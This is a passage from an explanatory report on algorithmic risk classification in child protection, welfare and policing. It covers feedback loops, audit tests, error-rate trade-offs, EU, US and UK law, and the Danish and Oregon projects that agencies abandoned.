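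But an investigation can send a family to new services, whose staff may also report it, so a different reporter isn't proof of an independent concern. Both studies also measure only who calls, not whether a longer file makes the agency more likely to investigate the next call or remove the child. A risk model can create that loop even if nobody reports the family more often, especially if it uses permanent variables like the "ever in" ones in Allegheny County.

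Evidence on the feedback loop in other tools is mixed. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) found in a simulation that a bias too small to detect in one round of scoring can grow into a visible gap between groups after several rounds. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between predictive and ordinary patrols. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the software. The trial is evidence against an immediate effect, but it lasted only months and could have missed a loop that builds up over years.

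Withholding help can also make a prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards. Suppose that, with treatment, 70 of 100 patients in group A and 50 of 100 in group B would survive. A model predicts this correctly, and doctors decide not to treat group B because the treatment is unpleasant and often fails. Only 30 patients in group B then survive, so 20 more people die, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

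In this example, comparing predictions with results would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 50 survivors in B and there were 30. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, it would predict 30, and the comparison would no longer reveal the problem. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

### Parents who stay away

People who know that asking for help creates a record may stop asking. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 74 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, about why they hesitated to call child protection even when they suspected that a child was being abused. One reason was empathy for the parent, according to Georgia Tech's *Exploring Empathy in Mothers' Decisions to Call Child Protective Services*. Fong also observed investigations in Connecticut and interviewed about 100 people involved in them, as she explains in the Council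 on Contemporary Families' *The Tool We Have*. Professionals often reported families in the hope that the agency would get them help, but the investigations left mothers wary of the schools, clinics and other services that might report them again, even after the agency had closed the case.

Washington interviewed 13 Black parents in New York City for Just Tech. One mother, called Kassy in the essay, went to a police station three months after giving birth to report that her child's father had assaulted her. An officer reported her to the child abuse hotline. Caseworkers arrived that night and told her to undress the baby. She later signed a medical release without reading it properly because, she said, she wanted them out of her life. The agency found no maltreatment but still referred her to support services, and she walked out of a group session that felt to her like an experiment. Another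 mother said the agency stopped her visits with her children after she refused to sign.

These accounts are good evidence of fear and pressure, but the parents feared the agency. Only two of the 13 knew that it used algorithms, and parents can't be frightened away by a score they have never heard of. The score could still make matters worse if it leads to closer monitoring. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, Virginia Eubanks argues that parents who fear a high score may avoid public services, and that the resulting stress could lead to the abuse the model predicts. This is plausible, but she doesn't measure it. A researcher could start by checking whether fewer parents used addiction or mental health clinics after a county publicised its model.

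The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying things because people can respond. A quark behaves the same whatever physicists call it, but a person who learns of their diagnosis may take on the behaviour associated with it, or resist it, and doctors may then have to change their description of the condition. Hacking called this a "looping effect". One of his main examples was multiple personality. After American clinicians began to publicise the diagnosis in the 1970s, many more patients received it, and the number of personalities each patient reported tended to rise.

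In the example of the two districts only the records changed, but in Hacking's loop the people change too. They don't have to know their label for this to happen, because he thought classifications also affect people through the institutions that use them. If caseworkers watch a mother more closely because of a secret score, she may say less to them, and they may record that she is uncooperative. Hacking's evidence came from the history of psychiatry and similar cases, so it doesn't show how common this is with risk scores.

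Missing information can also count against people who did not choose to withhold it. In Rotterdam, caseworkers were less likely to write comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch. Lighthouse Reports found that the missing comments slightly raised the score of a typical young migrant, so difficulty communicating with an official added slightly to how suspicious such a person looked.

### Counting children in family videos

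Researchers who want to protect people can expose them to new risks. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues describe a journalist who wanted stricter rules for "family vlogs", YouTube videos in which parents earn money by filming their home life. The journalist asked the lead researcher to run a year of videos from a very successful Dutch channel through image-recognition software. The software would count how often the children appeared, as evidence of child labour, and identify the emotions on their faces, as evidence of psychological exposure. It would also find scenes with partial nudity, to show the risk that viewers would sexualise the children.

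The team designed a system for the first task, counting appearances, and then stopped before running it so that they could examine their own decisions:

| Stage | What the team chose | Cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Four popular channels instead of one, sampled frame by frame, with the data deleted after use | Less focus on one family, but more children under inspection |
| Defining the measure | Whether any child is in the frame, with no tracking of individual children | Can't show that one sibling appears far more than another |
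| Running the software (planned) | Models on local servers that always give the same answer, plus a manual check of 5,000 frames | Rules out more powerful commercial systems |
| Publishing (planned) | Totals for each channel, with no names or screenshots | Weaker material for a campaign |

The measure the researchers chose avoids creating an archive of identified children's faces. They also objected to the other two tasks because emotion software trained on adults could misread a child who is screaming in play, and a nudity detector could make an ordinary bath look suspicious. The system they designed still has weaknesses. The model that separates children from adults learned from pictures of faces, so it may miss a child who is on film but has turned away from the camera. And because the team chose channels for their popularity, some readers might guess which ones they were.

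Martinez Pandiani and colleagues identify four ways in which research like this can make people more vulnerable. *Exposure* means that a passing moment stays visible for longer. A child's tantrum in an old video may be hard to find, but a database of frames labelled "distress" makes it searchable. *Monetisation* means that researchers, like the platform, profit from the children, though through grants and reputation instead of advertising. *Narrative fixing* means that a label such as "sad" or "exploited" defines the child, whatever the child thinks now or later. *Algorithmic optimisation* means that families change their behaviour to suit the measure. If regulators judged channels by an emotion score, parents might coach their children to smile more.

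Coached smiles, a hypothetical example, would be a looping effect in Hacking's sense. Exposure has the firmest basis, because copying and labelling thousands of frames creates data that can leak or be reused. The other three are arguments about what could follow. The team studied only its own case, under European law, and never finished it. It did not measure harm to any child or test whether its list of questions would help another team make better decisions. The paper therefore helps identify the choices involved, but it is weak evidence of how often protective research causes harm.

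A simpler method might have met the journalist's main need without a face detector or a database. If a person watched 100 randomly chosen moments from the videos and saw a child in 80 of them, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Under European data protection law, as the researchers describe it, they should consider less intrusive alternatives like this one. A manual count would not work for millions of videos, though, and a platform regulator may need figures on that scale.

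### People whom nobody flags

Stopping the project also has a drawback, because the parents can go on filming. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues think testimony should often be enough, but they accept that institutions often ignore a harm until someone presents it as data. Children missing from the statistics may therefore get no protection.

People who need money or care can also be harmed when a system fails to recognise their need. In 2006 Indiana signed a $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies including IBM to automate applications for its welfare programmes. The system treated a forgotten signature or a software fault as a possible attempt at fraud. Over three years Indiana refused one million applications, 54% more than in the previous three, according to Scientific American. Some of those refusals were surely correct, and the recession that began in late 2007 probably brought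 in more applications. The state cancelled the contract in 2009 under pressure from the public, legislators of both parties and local governments. Avoiding labels would not have fixed the system's failure to recognise people in need.

The mothers in Providence show how avoidance and neglect can occur together. A neighbour who suspects abuse but doesn't report it may spare a struggling parent a needless investigation, or leave a child in danger. Child Welfare Monitor's *We are not here to save children*, by a former child protection worker, examines children in Washington, DC, who died of abuse or neglect between 2019 and 2021 after their families had been in contact with the city's agency, and argues that the agency did too little. Deaths like these are the most serious harm in this debate, but a review of children who died can't show how many similar families the agency left alone without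 any harm, or how many investigations it would have taken to save one child.

The randomised trial in Colorado is better evidence that classification can protect people, because children seemed to come to less harm if staff could see their scores. Chicago's police were also warned that the people on their list were in danger of being murdered, but they made a formal offer of help in only one of the city's 22 districts. There, the commander or a deputy visited with a non-profit that arranged services for former offenders.

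## How can a classification be tested, contested or refused?

The reporters who obtained and tested Rotterdam's model could show what raised a person's score, but without the results of the city's investigations they could not show how often the score was wrong. Outsiders can test an at-risk category only with the material they get from the agency, and the people in the category usually have far less.

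### One test for each stage

An auditor can go through the same stages as the people who built the system and ask a question at each one:

| Stage | Question | Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Who has little or nothing on file? | Compare the people in the data with a census or survey of the same area | Totals for each group |
| Label | Do people with equal scores suffer equal harm? | Compare the scores with an outcome that the agency does not decide | Individual scores, linked to outside records |
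| Variables | Does the model need this information? | Retrain without a group of variables and list who moves in or out of the category | Training data and the training method |
| Inputs | Would one different fact change the result? | Change that fact and rescore | The model, or a way to submit cases to it |
| Threshold | Who enters and leaves when the cut-off moves? | Recount the flags and errors at several cut-offs | Scores and outcomes |
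| Unit | How often is the message that staff see wrong? | Recalculate the errors for whatever staff decide about, such as a household | Scores, household identifiers and display rules |
| Action | What does a flag do to people? | Compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it | Scores, decisions and later outcomes |

The label test matters most because several of the other tests rely on it. If an auditor counts errors against a biased label, the model that copies the bias best will appear to make the fewest errors. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to run this test on hospital software because one hospital held both the scores and the blood tests.

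Finding the people a system misses is much harder than checking the people it flags. In the worked example with 10,000 people and a base rate of 2%, the system flagged 1,140 people and missed 40 people with the outcome among the other 8,860. An auditor who examined 500 flagged people would find about 70 with the outcome, which is enough for a fair estimate. An auditor who examined 500 unflagged people would find about two, and one time in ten would find none and might conclude that the system misses nobody. An auditor can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more likely, and then reweighting the results.

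To test whether a model needs some information, an auditor should remove related variables together. If a file records both a parent's nights in jail and their criminal charges, removing only one may change little because the other carries most of the same information. The auditor should then check who changes category and how accurate the model is among the highest scores, since the agency acts on those. In Allegheny County, the ACLU and HRDAG found that the families marked as high risk could change while overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

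An auditor can change one fact in a person's record and rescore it without the training data. In a logistic regression, each variable adds a fixed amount to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated risk. If a record of mental health treatment adds 0.5, it raises one family's estimated risk from 5% to 8% and another's from 40% to 52%. With a cut-off of 50%, the record puts the second family in the category but not the first. An auditor should count the people whom the change moves across the cut-off, because the average change in score does not show how many people cross.

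A test that changes one trait in a record and compares the scores can understate the trait's influence. Changing "disabled" to "not disabled" leaves the person's clinic visits and benefit payments as they were, and those can still raise the score.

When an auditor compares groups at a given threshold, the answer depends on which error they count. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FNR the share of true cases that the system misses. The share of people without the outcome who are flagged anyway, FPR, is

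FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, in work on criminal risk scores. Take two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates:

| | Group with a 10% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| People flagged by mistake | 60 | 120 |
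| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of people without the outcome who are flagged | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

The agency can truthfully report that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, even though people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the second group. While the base rates differ, only a perfect model could make all three error rates equal across the groups. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, based on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a visit from an investigator, the rate of flags among people without the outcome matters a great deal. The base rates usually come from the agency's own label, so they may be wrong too.

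The errors also have to be measured for the unit that staff act on, which is a household in Allegheny County, an investigation in New York and an account on a platform.

An agency's own auditors could run most of these tests without publishing anyone's data. Outsiders have needed an agency's cooperation, as in Allegheny County, or a freedom of information request, as in Denmark. If a private company owns the model, as in Nevada, the agency's best chance to secure access is before it signs the contract.

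### What a flagged person can do

A person can contest a classification only if they know about it. New York's child protection agency doesn't tell families or their lawyers when its model flags a family, so a parent can only argue about what the investigators did next. The agency has a reason to keep the flag from its caseworkers, who might treat the family with more suspicion if they knew, but that doesn't justify keeping it from the family permanently. The agency could tell them once the case closes.

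Once notified of a classification, a person needs an explanation of it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the check used and how, and that handing over a formula is not enough. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which would apply the auditor's rescoring test to one person.

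An explanation of a score is most useful when a record is wrong. Suppose a mother's file contains a jail record that belongs to someone else with the same name. She can prove the mistake, the agency can delete the record, and her score falls. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected.

Suppose the record is accurate, and she did spend one night in jail at nineteen. She learns from the explanation that her score would be lower without it, but she can't do anything with that information. There is no error to correct, and an appeal against the calculation fails because the software applied the right weight to a true fact. She objects to the rule itself, because she thinks a night in jail twenty years ago shouldn't count against a parent. Only a body with power over the rule, such as a court, a legislature or a public board that approves the variables, can answer that objection.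 An expiry date, like the one Pennsylvania sets for old maltreatment reports, would fix the problem for her and for everyone with a similar record.

Predictions and inferred attributes such as distress are even harder to disprove, because no document can settle them. An appeal has to go to someone who can look at the person's circumstances and drop the flag. Appeals will often come too late to stop the first consequence. In Denmark, for example, a social worker has to assess a report within 24 hours. But an appeal can still get the flag removed from the file before it affects another decision.

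The GDPR also gives people a limited right to refuse. A person can object when a public body profiles them to carry out a public task, and the body must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. An agency would probably have such grounds when somebody has reported abuse, but it would have a weaker case for running a model that scans every family in a town.

### Deduced traits and automated scores in EU law

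The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Organisations may use them only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Many systems hold none of this data but can infer it from other data, so it matters whether the restriction covers inferences.

A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put the declarations online. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that publishing a declaration that names a person's spouse or partner counts as processing special category data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it (C-184/20). In a 2024 case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the Court held that a customer's order is health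 data even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may have bought it for somebody else (C-21/23). It had already ruled in a 2023 case involving Meta that the restriction on processing special category data applies whether or not the information is correct (C-252/21).

On this reasoning, an advertiser's list of people "prone to depression" would probably be health data even if most people on it were well. The rule may reach too far, because a postcode can also indicate ethnicity, and the Court has not said how probable a deduction must be to count. The rule also limits companies more than governments, which can pass a law to authorise the processing.

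A separate GDPR rule restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies often respond that a human makes the final decision, but SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, weakens that argument. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after Schufa, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. Schufa argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the lender would owe the applicant an explanation that only Schufa could give.

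It is unclear how strongly staff must rely on a score for this to apply. Staff in Allegheny County often override the high-risk protocol, and a European court could decide a case like that either way. A home investigation would probably count as a significant effect, but an internal review like New York's might not.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It came out of a wider package that the European Commission published in November 2025. The package also proposed changes to the GDPR, including new wording for the rule on automated decisions, but the July regulation does not rewrite that rule.

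The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this effect. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learns to encourage an addict's drug use, even if nobody at the company has labelled the user as vulnerable. But a company can compile a list of vulnerable people without breaching the ban, because it covers only exploitation. It also isn't obvious that loneliness or a bad week counts as a disability or a social situation. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment to the Act removed nothing that was already in force and lengthened the list of banned practices from eight to ten. The two additions,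 which took effect on 2 December 2026, concern AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, by contrast, have been delayed. Providers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight, and many public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using the systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, these duties were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

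Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, and systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. A European version of Chicago's list would therefore be high-risk. The annex does not name child protection, so a model that ranks families for investigation is less certain to be high-risk. The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

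The amendment also helps auditors. Testing a model for ethnic bias usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which is special category data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the new text extends the legal basis for processing data to detect bias.

### American disability and civil rights law

The United States has no general right to an explanation of a government score, so people have to rely on older rules such as the constitutional guarantee of due process. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the state's formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process. In 2017 another judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim that they had no way to check the secret performance scores that could lead to their dismissal. Due process mainly protects against the loss of something such as a benefit, a job or custody of a child. A child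 welfare hotline score comes well before a custody hearing, and a court may regard it as only a reason to look more closely.

Disability law offers a firmer basis. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local agencies, and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers bodies that receive federal money. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid agencies to use eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary, and require safety rules to be based on actual risks, not on stereotypes or generalisations. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule under section 504 that applies similar principles to parents in the child welfare system, and Texas and other states sued to overturn it. A parent whose diagnosis raised a score can point to a specific variable. The agency can reply that the diagnosis does predict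 danger, or that a screener weighed all the facts. The Justice Department's inquiry into the Allegheny tool has apparently not settled these arguments.

Racial discrimination claims have become harder to win. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. For decades, its federal regulations also covered *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule has an unjustified unequal effect. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the government. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. A family suing under Title VI would have to prove intentional discrimination, which is very hard when a model leaves out race but uses neighbourhood or jail records correlated with race.

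### The British government's position

Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but later EU rulings such as SCHUFA do not bind its courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make automated decisions more freely than before, provided that they tell people, let them respond and offer a human review. Stricter limits remain for special category data.

For social care in England, the government sets out its position in guidance that councils have no legal duty to follow. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the health department on 20 November, covers children's and adults' services and aims to support "safe adoption". The announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), presents AI mainly as a way to save time.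 Its examples include transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching case histories and identifying gaps in support. It reports that a pilot in Swindon cut social workers' administrative time by 63%. It does not mention predicting which children will come to harm.

These uses can still affect how a council classifies a family. If software summarises ten years of notes and repeats a neighbour's suspicion as fact, a social worker who reads the summary may judge a parent dangerous, even without a risk score. The family would find that sentence even harder to contest than a score.

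Councils that want a predictive tool can follow the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), which covers the process from defining the problem to retiring the tool. Its companion, *Ethics triage self-assessment tool to identify risks* (2024), recommends 25 checks that a council carries out on its own project before development starts. The government does not know how widely councils use such tools, and said in a call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), that it had "limited information" on the use of AI.

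Some English evidence supports critics of prediction. In 2020 the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care reported on models it had built with four councils. None reached the minimum accuracy the researchers had set, and on average the models missed four out of five children at risk. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a campaign page, quotes the centre's conclusion that good prediction in this field is "very challenging". The centre also cited an American contest in which 160 teams used years of survey data to predict how children would be doing at fifteen. The best entries did little better than a formula with four variables.

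These results do not prove that prediction always fails. Allegheny County's scores correlate with injuries, but the county had records from jails, clinics and benefit offices that the English models mostly lacked. A council therefore can't assume that an American result will hold for its own data.

Redden, in *Predictive Analytics and Child Welfare*, argues that agencies are introducing these systems before adequate review and before the public has debated whether to use them at all. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), a review of research, recommends involving social workers and people with experience of social work from the design stage. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* links councils' interest in predictive analytics to budget pressure and to reviews of child deaths that services had failed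 to prevent. 4PB's *Predictive AI in children's social care* (2026), a summary of an article by the barrister Baljinder Bath, says that predictive AI could do good but could damage marginalised groups if councils use it carelessly.

### Projects that agencies dropped

Denmark has gone further than England in refusing prediction, although no law required it to. Ratner and Schrøder's *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services* examines all four Danish attempts to build child protection algorithms between 2017 and 2022, using 39 interviews and the projects' internal documents. None of the four was fully implemented.

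| Project | What it was for | What happened | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladsaxe | Finding families at risk before anyone reported them | Ended before it was complete | Public anger over surveillance, no legal basis |
| Decision Support | Scoring reports about children | Researchers now test it only on artificial cases | Age bias, doubts about legality |
| Municipality X | Picking out urgent reports among about 7,000 a year | Runs in the background, with no effect on decisions | Low accuracy, staff distrust |
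| Municipality Y | Finding reports in an email inbox | Shut down | No visible benefit, cost, data protection problems |

Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to build a model that combined data on parents' unemployment, substance abuse and missed appointments with dentists and health nurses. A caseworker would offer help to the families the model flagged, and the families could decline. Officials argued that this was not surveillance, because only the computer would see everyone's data. Gladsaxe needed an exemption from privacy rules to merge the data without consent. The ministry liked the idea so much that it preferred to change the law for every municipality. In March 2018 the government cited the model in a plan to combat so-called ghettos, as a way to find minority children in need of protection. The press attacked the plan, several parties withdrew their support, and Gladsaxe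 was left without a legal basis for merging the data.

The team behind Decision Support, the model that scored teenagers above babies, gave up testing it on real cases after a legal scholar objected. The scholar argued that the law requires social workers to consider for each child which information to collect, and that a model that always collects the same data can't do this. The state's lawyers had approved the trial and confirmed their opinion in March 2022, but the team thought the opinion left too much doubt and expected more public criticism.

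The other two municipalities had seen these disputes and designed their tools to avoid them. Municipality X showed staff the software's results only in weekly meetings, after they had decided which reports were urgent. In Municipality Y, staff treated the tool as a search function, and it eventually began to mark emails incorrectly. A new manager asked about the bill, and the municipality decided 40,000 kroner a year was too much for a tool that made no difference. Public controversy therefore explains only part of what happened, and much of the rest was ordinary failure.

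In 2022, Oregon withdrew a model, inspired by Allegheny County's, that its child abuse hotline had used since 2018. Weeks after the Associated Press reported on research into racial gaps in the Allegheny scores, Oregon officials told staff to stop using the state's tool by the end of June. They said they wanted to reduce disparities in which families social workers investigate. A spokesman added that the tool would not work with the state's new screening process, but declined to give details of any disparities. Without those details, the withdrawal is weak evidence that the tool had widened racial gaps. Oregon replaced it with Structured Decision Making, a set of standard questions that screeners answer about each report, so the state still sorts families, but without the statistical model.

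### Repair the model, offer help or stop predicting

Repairing a model works best when somebody can measure what it is meant to predict, as hospitals can measure illness. Amsterdam had no such measure of welfare fraud, which it could detect only by investigating people, and its reweighted model did not hold up in the live pilot. Child protection agencies can measure part of what they want to predict, because hospital records can confirm some injuries but very little neglect. A repaired model should therefore have to pass a check against outside records, not just achieve a higher AUC on the agency's own label.

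An agency can limit its use of data to offering help that people may decline, which makes wrongly flagging someone much less harmful. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?*, the London borough of Barking and Dagenham similarly argues that linked data could help a council with a shrinking budget support residents at the right moment.

A parent may not feel free to decline an offer from an agency that can take their child away. The mothers Fong interviewed were wary of services for similar reasons. Allegheny County tries to deal with this in Hello Baby, a programme for new parents that began in 2020. It uses a predictive model to decide which families to offer the most support, lets parents opt out of the scoring, and promises not to use the scores in child protection decisions. A later administration could withdraw that promise, so a legal ban on reuse would be safer. An agency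 could also avoid prediction by offering the service to everyone. In the worked example, this would take nearly nine times as many offers, but it would also reach the 40 people whom the model missed.

Abandoning a tool is the right choice if the tool makes no difference, as in Municipality Y, or if it triggers compulsory action and nobody can check its predictions. But abandoning a tool that works, as the one in the Colorado trial seems to have done, loses its benefits. The older methods that replace a model also need testing, as the case of the VI-SPDAT shows.

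The Danish researchers' decision also means that they can't find out whether their tool would have protected children. Workshops with invented cases can show how social workers react to a score, but invented cases have no outcomes to compare with the scores. One compromise is to calculate scores for real cases and keep them hidden, as the Colorado researchers did for their control group, and then compare the scores with what happened to the children. Hidden scores can't influence anybody's decision, but this method uses families' records without asking them, so the privacy objection that helped to end the Gladsaxe project would still apply.
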